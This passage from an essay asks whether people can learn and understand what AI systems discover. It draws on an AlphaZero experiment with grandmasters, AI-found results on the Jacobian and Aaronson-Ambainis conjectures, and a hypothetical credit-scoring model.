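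The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that might represent chess concepts. They kept a pattern only if they could teach it to another version of the program by means of example positions, and only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people. Four leading grandmasters then took part in three stages:

1. They chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts.
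2. They studied the moves that AlphaZero preferred in such positions.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often in the last stage than in the first.

So people can learn at least some concepts from a machine that never studied human games. They learned these concepts from examples, without anyone putting them into words, much as a student of old chemistry learns to use "phlogiston". Fazi could therefore accept the result and still deny that anyone had translated AlphaZero's concepts. But the result counts against the objection, which depends on the stronger claim that people cannot learn a machine's abstractions well enough to act on them.

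The experiment had only four participants. It had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers also discarded concepts that they could not teach to another program. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many they are unable to learn.

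### Mathematics found by AI

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical results that had eluded people for decades, which let experts test whether they could follow them. One result concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial map passes a test, based on its derivatives, that shows it can be reversed near every point, then another polynomial map reverses it everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

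In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao worked through the result and noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Verifying it takes only calculation, which does not by itself explain why anyone would try those formulas. But if brute force is unlikely to produce them, there is probably some structure behind them for mathematicians to find.

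In early November 2026, a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot find the answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof checker Lean certified the proof, so people could have accepted it without understanding it. But Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the long argument and understood it.

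These cases show that a machine can find something people had missed and that people can then understand it, but not that anybody understands how the machine found it. The experts read the proof without examining the parameters of the model that wrote it. These systems may also have more in common with people than AlphaGo Zero does, because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics. So the proofs are strong evidence against the idea that people will be unable to understand anything a learned system discovers, but only weak evidence against Fazi's claim about the system's internal abstractions.

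The people who understood these results, like the four grandmasters, were among the best in their fields. "Human terms" may therefore mean terms that only a few specialists can use. The applicant would depend on them to tell her what they had found, as most people depend on mathematicians to tell them that a theorem is true.

### Decisions that nobody can prove

A proof contains the reasons for believing its conclusion, so someone who follows it doesn't need to know how a machine found it. A credit score of 20 comes without reasons, so to check whether the score is sound, a loan officer has to know something about how the model arrived at it or judge the application on other grounds. Chess falls between these cases. There is usually no proof that a move is best, but, as Robbins noted, a win can show that a strange move was good.

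Suppose researchers found a pattern in the lender's model that loan officers had no word for, perhaps a certain rhythm of spending in the weeks before payday. As in the experiment with the grandmasters, the researchers could show officers some examples and then test, on old loans, whether the officers had become better at predicting defaults. If they had, they would have learned something from the model, and they could show the applicant what they meant with examples from her own account.

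But the model's success might come from hundreds of weak correlations with no idea in common, in which case no set of examples would teach anyone what the model has learned. Chess and mathematics may be unusually favourable cases, because results there often depend on a structure that an expert can see once someone points it out, and nobody has shown that the same is true of credit records.

Even a pattern that the officers could learn might be a bad reason for refusing someone. The rhythm of spending might be common among people who are paid weekly, whether or not they repay their debts. A grandmaster who learns a winning idea can simply use it, but the officers would still have to decide whether it was fair to refuse the applicant because of how she is paid. If they could not learn the pattern, they would not know that they had to consider whether the refusal was fair on those grounds.
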